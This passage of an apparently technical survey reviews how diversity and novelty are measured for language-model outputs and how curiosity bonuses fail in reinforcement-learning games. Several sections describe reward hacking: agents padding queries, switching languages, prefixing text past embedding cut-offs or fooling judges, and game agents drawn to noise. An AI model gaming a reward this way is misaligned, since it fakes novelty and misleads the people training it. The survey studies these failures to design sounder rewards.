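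They also released a larger benchmark of 6,000 sets, half of them selected so that counting distinct word sequences does not indicate how varied the content is. The embedding metrics all did worse on that half. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a flaw in the benchmark. Its low-diversity sets paraphrase specific, dramatic endings, which score as more surprising under a language model than ordinary, varied ones. A metric based on surprise can therefore give wrong results even if it handles rewording well. On the benchmark's three-word prompts, a sentence embedding reached 90% accuracy in the same paper.

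### What newer embeddings respond to

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each of 90 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, first for overall similarity and then separately for similarity in meaning and in form. The cosine similarity of whole answers, computed with a recent embedding model, had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and 0.140 with the form ratings, though the correlation with form could be due to chance. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

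The same embedding model did better, at 0.606, when the researchers matched the answers sentence by sentence. So part of the weakness comes from reducing a whole answer to one list of numbers. BLEU, an old measure of shared word sequences, reached 0.538. Ordinary answers with the same content tend to share words, whereas Tevet and Berant's workers were deliberately rewording, which may explain why this result seems at odds with theirs. With only 90 pairs, the gap between BLEU and the whole-answer embedding could also be chance.

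People's ratings of form correlated most strongly with whether both answers used lists (0.590), and also with length (0.412). Embedding similarity correlated only weakly with either, at 0.139 and 0.075 across 500 pairs. This suggests that an agent would earn little novelty reward by turning a paragraph into bullet points. Padding might still earn reward, because the pairs had only ordinary differences in length, and adding irrelevant text also changes the content being embedded.

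Embeddings also differ in whether they are designed to capture meaning or style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance between essays on a meaning embedding was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. On a style embedding, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The choice of embedding can therefore determine whether the models' essays score as equally diverse or only about a quarter as diverse as people's.

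Mathematics provides a stricter test because two correct solutions to the same problem share the answer and much of the notation. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people with engineering backgrounds whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach or different ones, for example if one used algebra and the other geometry. The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of 80 pairs.

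The researchers then rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for instance by replacing y = mx + b with mx − y + b = 0. After these small edits, solutions with the same approach were further apart than original solutions with different approaches, both on a measure of shared word pairs and in embeddings. A reward based on either measure would therefore be higher for new notation than for a new method.

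Lee and colleagues also compared sets of four solutions. The metrics usually scored a set with two approaches as more varied than a set with one, but they were much worse at distinguishing three approaches from two, or four from three. A score like this can detect complete repetition but give little guidance to a model that already varies its answers somewhat.

### NoveltyBench's classes of equivalent answers

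Researchers can also judge whether two answers differ enough to count separately, instead of scoring their similarity on a scale. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, call two answers functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would not benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this definition.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers themselves. They used 1,000 to train a classifier, a small language model that outputs "equivalent" or "different", and kept 100 for testing. To count the distinct answers in a sample, the program takes each answer in turn and compares it with a random member of each existing class. It puts the answer in the first class where the classifier finds a match. If there is no match, the answer starts a new class.

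The paper reports 79% agreement between the classifier and the human labels in its main text, but 71% in an appendix. With 100 test pairs, either figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points. The classifier still did better than BLEU and other standard similarity metrics. But the test measures agreement with the authors' own labels, and other people may disagree with them about what would benefit a user.

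Errors in comparing pairs of answers can add up when the program groups the answers into classes. Suppose each comparison has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Ten equivalent answers would then produce 2.0 classes on average, and ten answers that all differ would produce only 5.5. The real classifier must do better than this on clear cases, because the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had a wider range of averages, from 1.76 to 6.74 classes per ten answers. But a small difference between two models' counts may reflect the classifier's errors more than a difference between the models.

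The classifier also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) had to train a second classifier for mathematics because NoveltyBench covers only tasks without a checkable answer.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can make the same judgement without special training. In the mathematics study, GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of pairs. It disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed with each other. On the 16 pairs that had split the annotators, which Lee and colleagues had settled themselves, it disagreed on 10, so it did no better than a coin toss on unclear cases.

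*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared a judging model, embeddings and shared word sequences on 58,090 answers from three small language models. Each measure scored how new an answer was relative to ten ordinary answers to the same prompt. The judge's and embeddings' scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 when averaged for each combination of model, dataset and sampling method, 0.79 for individual answers, and only 0.38 among ten answers to the same prompt.

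The last figure matters most for training, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A measure can rank two systems well by originality and still be a poor guide to which of their answers to reinforce. The paper argues that noise cannot explain the disagreement, because each measure gives stable results across different halves of the prompts. But that check used averages over many answers, so noise in the judge's five-point scores could still explain some of the low agreement within a prompt.

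Judges also disagree with each other. When five judging models scored the same outputs, their agreement was 0.654 for novelty and 0.392 for diversity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge used in the paper's main experiments gave diversity scores 0.62 to 1.16 points higher, on average, than the other four.

When a model judges novelty, the wording of its instructions can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested how accurately models pick the more novel of two research ideas, using labels taken from peer reviews as the correct answers. Plausible edits to the instructions changed accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and an edit that helped one model could push another below chance. Even when people had written all the ideas, a single edit changed a strong model's accuracy by over 20 points. More reasoning and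 access to related papers helped little.

Part of the problem is that people disagree about novelty too. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three people rated ideas for what the paper calls global novelty, and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.143. The judging model's scores had a correlation of 0.504 with the average of the three ratings. If the raters' errors are independent, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.58, because the average is so noisy. The model came close to that limit, which is weak evidence that its scores measure novelty.

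*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) used a language model's ratings as the standard for checking other diversity metrics, partly because people tend to confuse variety with quality. Tevet and Berant had noticed this in pilot experiments, where people gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written. But language models are biased too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, made two families of small models more swayed by length and display order when they chose the better of two stories. If models that judge novelty are also swayed by length, padding could raise novelty scores.

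### Emotional arcs and openings in stories

General similarity scores do not show which kind of sameness is present, so some researchers measure one feature at a time. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, tracks how the mood of a story rises and falls (its emotional arc) and what type of opening it has. Both became less varied even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that human preference data unintentionally favours certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this signal. A method that preserves variety in wording or embedding distance would not stop this.

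*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) sorted stories by people and by GPT-4, a leading model at the time, into standard arcs. A gradual fall in fortune accounted for 14.6% of the human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's, while a gradual rise accounted for 4.4% of the human stories and 13.0% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's stories followed a fall with a recovery, which was also the most common arc in the human stories.

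*Narrative Flattening* (2026) examined how the open model OLMo continued stories from *The New Yorker* at each stage of its post-training. Successive stages reduced conflict, surprise and curiosity and added neutral narration, until the stories were flatter than the human ones. Sadness and warmth changed comparatively little. Measuring only sadness would have missed the change, so the usefulness of a single-feature measure depends on which feature is chosen.

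These features can still be scored automatically. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scores each sentence for emotional intensity, smooths the scores into a curve and compares the curves across stories. It also compares where the turning points fall.

### Known weaknesses of embeddings

Embedding models process only a limited amount of text. One of the three that *One Model, Many Modes* tested cuts off everything after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other two cut off everything after 8,192. Two long reports that differ only after the cut-off get a similarity of 1. An agent could also put a new 384-token introduction in front of an old report, and the model with the 384-token limit would compare only the introduction.

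A model might also make its answers look more varied by switching languages. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to give varied answers, describes language switching and verbosity as forms of reward hacking and guards against them by deducting reward for answers that are in the wrong language or too long. How far a translation moves an embedding will depend on the embedding model, particularly on whether it learned to place translations close together.

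Negation may cause the opposite error, where texts with different meanings score as similar. "The valve is open" and "the valve is not open" share a topic and nearly all their words, but an agent checking a valve needs to know which is true. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives indirect evidence that embeddings miss logical differences. It found that post-training cut the effective number of different stories, as measured by embeddings, from 6.9 to about 2.6. The stories were still logically distinct by a score based on whether texts contradict or follow from each other, and on many tasks the variety of wording stayed level or rose. A direct test would compare the scores of sentence pairs that differ only by a "not" with the scores of paraphrases.

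The effect of a shared topic is better measured. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between different ideas, but the figure varied by prompt and was above 0.7 for 30 of the 50 prompts they examined. A model's general writing style does not seem to be the cause, because answers to unrelated prompts were about as similar when they came from the same model (0.111) as when they came from different ones (0.109). Since the figure varies by prompt, a fixed threshold, such as a penalty on anything above 0.7, would punish honest variation on some prompts and not on others.

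Cosine similarity can depend on arbitrary details of how a model scales its embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus proved this for certain linear models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). For example, a system might predict how much a user will like an item by multiplying their two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products. Tripling the first entry of every item's embedding and dividing the first entry of every user's embedding by three leaves all the predictions unchanged. But it moves two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8.

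The proof doesn't carry over directly to text embeddings, because many text embedding models are trained by adjusting cosine similarity itself, which removes this freedom. The choice of model may also matter less in practice than the example suggests, because the three models in *One Model, Many Modes* ranked the same outputs similarly, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.94. However, all three could miss the same differences.

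### Where embeddings do well

Comparing answers with embeddings takes little compute. Comparing every pair in a group of 64 takes 64 runs of an embedding model and some arithmetic, while a judge that reads two answers at a time has to make 2,016 comparisons. A judge can read a whole set at once, but Tevet and Berant found that people struggled with more than ten responses, and a language model may have similar trouble. Embeddings also work on almost any subject without new labels, whereas NoveltyBench's approach needed a new classifier for mathematics.

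Similarity scores can match people's judgements nearly as well as people agree with each other, if they are computed from the right input. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) asked people which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a third. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer for 86 of 100 triplets. The researchers then had GPT-5 break each story into abstract themes, actions and outcomes, and computed embeddings of these components. Comparing the embeddings matched people's answers 82% of the time, and having GPT-5 judge the stories directly matched them 81% of the time.

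Breaking up the stories takes extra processing, but each story needs it only once, however many comparisons follow. It should also remove much of the wording that an agent could vary, although the agent might then fool GPT-5 instead. The embeddings' agreement with people was also uneven. They did no better than chance when the first story was by a person and the other two were by different models, though there were only 11 such triplets and people found these hard too.

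Embeddings are often good enough for comparing systems over many answers. They need to be more accurate when used in rewards, because training acts on small differences between individual answers.

### Text written to maximise the score

Even a measure that agrees with people on ordinary text may fail on text produced to maximise it. An agreement rate is an average over the texts researchers collected, and training changes which texts appear. If a measure badly overrates 2% of a model's answers, a test would show it to be 98% reliable. But a group of 64 answers has a 73% chance of including at least one overrated answer, and training will tend to reinforce that answer.

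Lee and colleagues saw signs of this when they rewarded a model for using approaches that a judge considered different. During training, the number of distinct approaches fell by 18% according to the judge in the reward, and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in the reward. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the other judge before training and fewer afterwards. The judge in the reward was a smaller, cheaper model, and the 85% agreement with people was measured for GPT-5.2. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have been more reliable as the judge in the reward. Testing it on additional ordinary solutions would not show this either, because the solutions that might fool it may not appear until a model trains against it.

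## Experiments in games and simulators: agents drawn to noise

Researchers know the full state of a game or simulator, so they can compare where an agent went with the reward it earned there. Many of these experiments study curiosity, an intrinsic reward for observations the agent could not predict. In the best-known failure, an agent stays in front of a television because it can never predict the next picture.

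### Reward for prediction errors

A curious agent has a policy and also a second network, the predictor, which guesses what the agent will observe next. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent receives an observation x(t) and takes an action a(t).
2. The predictor f guesses the features of the next observation, φ(x(t+1)). Features are a compressed version of the picture, much like an embedding.
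3. The environment returns the real next observation, and the agent earns a bonus equal to the squared error, ‖f(x(t), a(t)) − φ(x(t+1))‖².
4. The predictor trains on what happened, so its error on similar steps falls, and the policy trains to earn more of the bonus.

When an agent is rewarded for encountering what it can't predict, familiar places stop earning reward, which pushes it towards new ones. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with this reward alone. One version scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

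The bonus is meant to reward things the agent has yet to learn, but it also rewards things the agent can never learn. Suppose the bonus is the squared prediction error, and in a new room it starts at 1 and halves with every visit. The total bonus from that room can never exceed 2. Suppose the agent also finds a television that shows black or white at random, coded as 0 and 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so every look gives a bonus of 0.25. After nine looks, the television's bonuses add up to 2.25, which is more than the room can provide over any number of visits.

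This can happen even in an environment that isn't random. Burda and colleagues point out that a predictor makes the same persistent errors if it is too weak or observes too little of the environment.

### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their games, so they built a test for it. Their maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

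The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two kinds of features. Random features come from a network with fixed random weights, which compresses the picture without regard to its content. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. Things the agent cannot affect, such as drifting clouds, don't help it predict the action, so the network can learn to leave them out.

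The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents eventually reached the goal consistently when trained for long enough.

Pathak and colleagues introduced inverse-dynamics features in 2017, the first fix in the recent line of work. These features help against noise that the agent cannot influence, but they fail when the agent has the remote control. To infer that the agent changed the channel, the network has to detect that the picture changed, so its features are likely to retain information about the screen.

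### Random network distillation

A second paper from the same year, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removes the need to predict the future. The method, RND for short, uses two networks. The target network g has fixed random weights, and a second network ĝ learns to copy its output. The bonus is the copying error on the new observation,

‖ĝ(x(t+1)) − g(x(t+1))‖².

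The target always gives the same output for the same picture, so ĝ doesn't have to predict anything that depends on chance. The error is large for unfamiliar pictures and shrinks as they become familiar. RND was the first method to beat average human performance on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, without demonstrations or access to the game's hidden state.

A television with 30 channels stops yielding reward once ĝ has learned all 30 pictures, but static or a very large supply of different pictures can keep yielding it for a long time. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* by adding an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next game frame with a random photograph. RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity explored better than methods that predict raw pixels when this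 action was absent, but both were vulnerable to the trap when it was available.

RND can also reward unwanted behavior when there is no noise. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount that its inventors saw agents "dancing with skulls", staying close to deadly hazards because such moments are rare and so earn a high bonus.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much of an RND agent's exploration can be taken up by noise. Their agent had to cross a maze of four rooms, from the top left to the bottom right. Its observation included an extra number that its actions could not influence. In the bottom-left room, this number was drawn at random from 0 to 11 at every step, and elsewhere it was always 0. To measure coverage, they divided the maze into 121 cells, or 371 when the same cell with a different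 number counted as a different place.

They compared RND with an agent that had no novelty bonus and always pursued a single goal. This agent moves towards states whose learned embeddings resemble the goal's. If it passes through states without finding the goal, training makes their embeddings less similar to the goal's, and the agent tries somewhere else.

| | RND agent | Goal-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
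| Coverage without noise | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Coverage with noise | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Success rate without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 11% | about 8% |

A coverage of 0.91 is about 338 cells. The maze has only 121 positions, so at least 217 of those cells were positions the agent had already visited, paired with a different random number. The RND agent also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it found the goal. Someone who judged exploration by coverage alone would conclude that the noise had helped the agent.

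The noise harmed task performance much less than it harmed exploration. The RND agent also earned a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as the novelty bonus, and the noise lowered its success rate only slightly more than it lowered the other agent's.

### Memory within an episode

*Never Give Up*, a 2020 method, adds a memory that the agent empties at the start of every episode. It compares the current observation's features with the most similar ones in memory and gives a bonus of

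1 / (√(sum of similarities to the nearest memories) + c) × min(max(α, 1), 5).

The constant c keeps the bonus finite when nothing in memory is similar. The factor α comes from RND and is high when the observation is unusual compared with the agent's whole history. Because α cannot reduce the bonus below its episodic value, a room that the agent has seen in a thousand earlier episodes still earns a bonus on the first visit in a new episode. This keeps the agent exploring, but similar forgetting between episodes let the video-game agents of Ashok and colleagues collect reward for the same event repeatedly.

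*Never Give Up* uses inverse-dynamics features, so a television with a remote control should be able to fool its agent in the same way. If the features retain the picture, each new picture is far from everything in the agent's memory.

A related method, which sets the bonus to the distance from the nearest observation in the episode's memory, shows this weakness. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by the same 0 and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus stayed higher for the random pairs.

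### Subtracting the expected noise

Another approach is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data can remove. The predictor of Mavor-Parker and colleagues has two outputs, a prediction ŝ of the next observation and an estimate σ̂² of how far the outcome will vary around it. The bonus is the average, over all the numbers in the observation, of

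(s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²,

where η is a weight. For the black-and-white television, both the squared error and the variance are 0.25, so the bonus is 0 when η is 1. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders* the researchers set η to 2, which would turn each look at that television into a loss of 0.25.

In another experiment, agents explored grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. When this action was available, agents rewarded for prediction error alone visited far fewer states, while agents with the corrected bonus explored almost as well as they did without it.

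The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the variance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that this estimate may become less reliable as the agent moves into unfamiliar territory, where a curiosity bonus matters most. If the predictor overestimates the noise in a new room, the agent has less incentive to enter it.

Another way to distinguish what an agent has not yet learned from what is random is to train several predictors and reward the agent when they disagree. On random static, the predictors should all learn to predict the same average, so they stop disagreeing even though their predictions are still wrong. But training many predictors takes a lot of compute, and they may agree too early.

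### Making sense of outcomes in hindsight

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, reward the agent for outcomes that remain hard to explain afterwards. They illustrate the idea with a bet on a die. Someone who bets on 6 and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die landed on a number from 1 to 5, which explains it. Someone who did not know the rules would still be puzzled by the loss.

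After each step, one network looks at what happened and produces a summary z of the part that was due to chance. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the earlier state, the action and z. The bonus is

(1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of z on the state and action,

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The networks train to make this sum small, while the agent seeks out steps where it is large. Without the second term, z could simply be a copy of the outcome. The reconstruction would then always be perfect, and the agent would never earn a bonus for anything.

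In their maze test, the agent saw only a small area around itself, and the researchers counted how many of four markers it reached. Without noise, every method reached all four. In one version, choosing to do nothing covered the next view with random pixels. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus immediately began choosing to do nothing over and over. RND also did much worse, while the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise. These results come from three runs per method. The researchers also tried ten Atari games in which exploration is especially hard, adding randomness to the controls. The hindsight bonus did better than the ordinary one in most of these games, but with a single run each.

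Hindsight removes the reward for random outcomes, but an agent can still earn reward for learning useless facts. If the television played the same endless film every time, each scene would be new and learnable, so an agent could earn reward by watching it.

### Rewarding learning progress

Rewarding learning progress is the oldest of these remedies. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, soon after the noise problem appeared. The agent earns reward when its predictor improves, and the predictor makes no lasting improvement on pure noise.

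The version by Hou and colleagues, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses the logarithm of the prediction error. An extra network estimates how large this value would have been before the predictor's last update, and the bonus is

expected log error before the update − log error now.

When the error in a new room falls from 1 to 0.5, the bonus is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69. In front of the black-and-white television, the error stays at 0.25, so the bonus is 0. Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends only on proportional improvement. Halving an error of 0.01 earns the same 0.69 as halving an error of 1, so an agent could keep earning reward for refining predictions that were already good.

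Hou and colleagues describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain, which is how much the predictor learns from new data. Their theorem shows only that, under its assumptions, the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. A larger bonus could still go with a smaller gain.

In one experiment, a car had to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The researchers removed the usual rewards and placed three new ones at random. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation.

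| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Distance to nearest observation in memory | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Disagreement among predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

With noise added, inverse-dynamics features went from nearly the best result to the worst. Learning progress lost the least, but it was well behind the leaders without noise. Its lead over disagreement among predictors in the noisy version could be chance, since each method had only five runs and the learning-progress result varied by 14.6 points.

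The same team tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 states. The learning-progress agent visited more states than its rivals in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 with a wall of static and 1,340 with an idle action that showed random photographs. Without noise, it visited about 1,269 states, as inferred from its average over the noisy and noise-free versions, slightly fewer than the memory-based method's 1,276. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. The team's own version of *Never Give Up* scored nothing in 50 million steps, but this is weak evidence because the original trained on billions of frames.

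Each repair tends to perform best in the paper that introduced it. Subtracting the predicted variance almost eliminated the problem in the experiments of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, but in the car experiment of Hou and colleagues the method lost 60% of its coverage. In the digit test, its bonus was higher for the random pairs at first and took about 400 training steps to fall to zero for both kinds of pair, so an agent would be drawn to noise in the meantime. Learning progress treated both kinds alike from the start.

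### Penalties on going back

*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalises actions that return the agent to a state it has already visited in the same episode, rather than rewarding novelty. The agent receives several cropped versions of its view, from wide to narrow, and the method looks for repeats in each. A narrow crop can reveal that the agent is facing the same door again even if something in the distance has changed. The agent learned efficiently in grid worlds and in small dungeon games that require using objects.

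This penalty resembles the similarity penalty of an agent that writes queries, but it counts only exact matches. Unlike with a curiosity bonus, looking at static earns nothing, but it avoids the penalty because no view repeats. An agent that walks five steps into a dead end must walk back through places it has seen and may lose reward at each one. So when the task reward is far away, waiting in front of static can score better than exploring. Cropping the observation should help if it removes the television from view, but not if the noise covers the whole observation.

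A revisit penalty also depends on what counts as a state. Returning to a locked door with the key is useful, but the penalty applies unless the state includes what the agent is carrying.

### How bonuses change play

Coverage gives little idea of how an agent plays after training, so Villalobos-Arias and colleagues drew heat maps of where their agents spent time, in addition to the comparisons with and without a cancelling correction. They used three bonuses: 1/√N for a state seen N times, inverse-dynamics curiosity, and a reward for randomness in the agent's choice of actions.

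On a map where the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, agents without a bonus learned the task in eight of ten runs, and agents with the counting or curiosity bonus learned it in all ten. On the largest map, only agents with a counting bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without the correction and six with it. But on a map of four rooms, where the goal and the starting point changed each time, all three plain bonuses lowered the average reward. Heat maps showed agents searching too much inside rooms, and the researchers concluded that the bonuses had probably distracted the agents.

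Overall, the bonuses more often moved play closer to what the researchers considered ideal. This result balances the television experiments, which were designed to make curiosity fail. An exploration bonus can improve an agent's behaviour, so behaving differently from an agent without a bonus is not in itself reward hacking.

Some of the differences may not come from the bonuses. On the map with two doors, the bonus for random actions had a weight of 0.000001. With six actions, it could add at most about 0.000002 per step, while finishing the task quickly earned close to 1. Yet these agents differed from those without a bonus by 0.99 on the study's scale from 0 to 2, the largest difference in the study. Chance differences between training runs seem a more likely cause. The study did not compare two groups of agents trained without a bonus, which would have shown how large such chance differences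 are.

### Distraction and self-made variation

In the four-room maze, the random number changes regardless of what the agent does. It distracts the agent, and removing the source of noise would solve the problem. An agent with a remote control decides when the noise appears but not what it looks like. An agent that pads its queries has more control, because it writes the variation itself.

Bastankhah and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to padding. They removed the random number and let the agent move freely up and down in a third dimension. The start and the goal were both at height 0, so going up was never useful. The maze now had 1,331 cells, and the RND agent visited about 65% of them, against 40% for the goal-seeking agent. The researchers take this as evidence that the goal-seeking agent concentrates on what matters. But only 121 cells are at height 0, so at least 411 of the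 roughly 532 cells the goal-seeking agent visited were also irrelevant.

Repairs designed for noise do little about this kind of variation, because moving up one level has a perfectly predictable result and leaves no randomness to subtract or account for. A reward based on learning progress fades once the predictor has learned how height works, but until then the agent is rewarded for learning something useless.

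An agent that pads its search queries with irrelevant words may earn a curiosity bonus, depending on what the predictor has to predict. A predictor that receives the query and predicts only the search results can learn that irrelevant words don't change them, and padding soon earns nothing. But if the observation includes the agent's own text, as a transcript does, random network distillation (RND) can give a bonus for each new string of padding because the observation is unfamiliar.

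In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Leaving a maze moves the banks to random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. The agent created this unpredictability using the game's ordinary features, without researchers adding a noisy television.

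The routine also raised the game score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. As scores rose, the agent covered much less of each maze. When the researchers subtracted the predicted variance, the agent explored more and scored poorly. Jarrett and colleagues later measured exploration by the score in the same game and reported that the trapped agent scored far below their own. The two teams used different agents, so their results need not conflict, but the earlier experiment shows that a high score in this game is poor evidence of exploration.

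### From small worlds to language-model agents

Simulators are good for establishing causes because researchers can run the same agent in the same maze with and without a television. If exploration collapses only when the television is there, they know the television caused it. They can also count exactly how many of the agent's "new" states were old places with new noise, which is much harder for a web-search agent.

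It is unclear how often language-model agents would do the same. In the television maze, one of the five actions changed the channel, so an untrained agent acting at random would take that action about every fifth step. A language model has vastly more possible actions but does not choose among them at random. It already rephrases queries often, but it may seldom call a clock or a random-number generator for no reason, so training is less likely to discover those sources of noise.

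The amount of noise also differs between games and web pages. In a game, static can fill an agent's whole view, and Jarrett and colleagues suggest that it then outweighs everything else the agent could learn about. In a web page, the random part may be only a timestamp or a request number. An exact-match check would still count the page as new every time, even though an embedding of it might hardly change. This matters for tool-using agents that are penalized for duplicate observations.

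Many of these agents trained on curiosity alone, so they had no task reward to lose by watching noise. Language-model agents usually train with a task reward too. The four-room experiment suggests that such a reward can keep an agent mostly on task, though the agent still wastes much of its exploration. But the task was a short walk through a maze, so it provides little evidence of how much a wasted search or tool call would matter for a language-model agent.

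## Experiments with sets of skills and teams of agents

The agents in the mazes earned reward for reaching new places. Other designs train several behaviours and reward each one for differing from the rest. In robotics, the behaviours are usually skills, such as walking left or jumping, that one robot can use for later tasks. In cooperative games, they are separate players, which researchers use as practice partners for an agent that will have to work with players it hasn't trained with.

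### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used reward for learning skills, known as DIAYN. The robot gets no task reward. Training goes as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a skill z at random, and the robot keeps it until the end.
2. The policy chooses each action from the current state and z.
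3. A classifier q looks at each state the robot reaches and guesses which skill is running.
4. The robot earns log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability that the classifier gave to the right skill and p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill.
5. The classifier trains to guess better, and the policy trains to make its skills easier to guess.

With two skills, the reward is 0 when the classifier gives each skill a probability of 0.5, and ln 2, or about 0.693, when it gives the correct skill a probability of 1. The classifier receives states and not actions, so the agent gets no reward for one kind of superficial variation, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it.

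If the classifier is as good as possible, the average reward equals the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. Mutual information doesn't measure how far apart the states are. Suppose a robot has two skills, and each keeps it near a different spot on a line, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The average reward is 0.690 if the spots are 6 millimetres apart and 0.693 if they are 6 metres apart, so the robot has almost nothing to gain from moving further.

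Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference is enough to tell two skills apart, so they added a bonus for acting as randomly as possible. Random actions spread out the states each skill visits, so the skills must move further apart to stay recognisable. In their experiments, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and a four-legged robot called Ant learned to jump and to walk in curves. They also proved that in a grid world the best solution covers every state, dividing the states evenly among the skills, with each skill visiting its share uniformly.

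Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested DIAYN in grid worlds and found that it did not promote exploration. The skills were hard to learn, and the reward favoured skills that could be told apart over visiting states evenly. Agents with a bonus for rarely visited states explored best when they received a simple code for each grid square, while a bonus for random actions held up better with images. The comparison is slightly unfair to DIAYN, because it spent part of its training budget learning skills without any task reward, while the other agents had the task reward throughout.

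In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that DIAYN taught Ant to hold different poses on the spot. With DIAYN, Ant and HalfCheetah ended episodes closer to their starting states, on average, than they would have with random actions. A robot that stays still is predictable, which makes its skill easy to guess. In a test where HalfCheetah had to jump hurdles, DIAYN's skills became less useful as skill training went on.

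These results look much worse than the original ones. One difference is that the Ant poses came from skills defined by continuous codes, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues used a fixed list of skills. Park and colleagues also point out that earlier work often produced movement by giving the classifier only the robot's position as input. That works, but it means the designer has decided in advance that skills should differ in position.

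### Rewarding distance

The alternative from Park and colleagues, LSD, treats z as a direction. A learned function φ turns each state into a point, and training maximises the average of

(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

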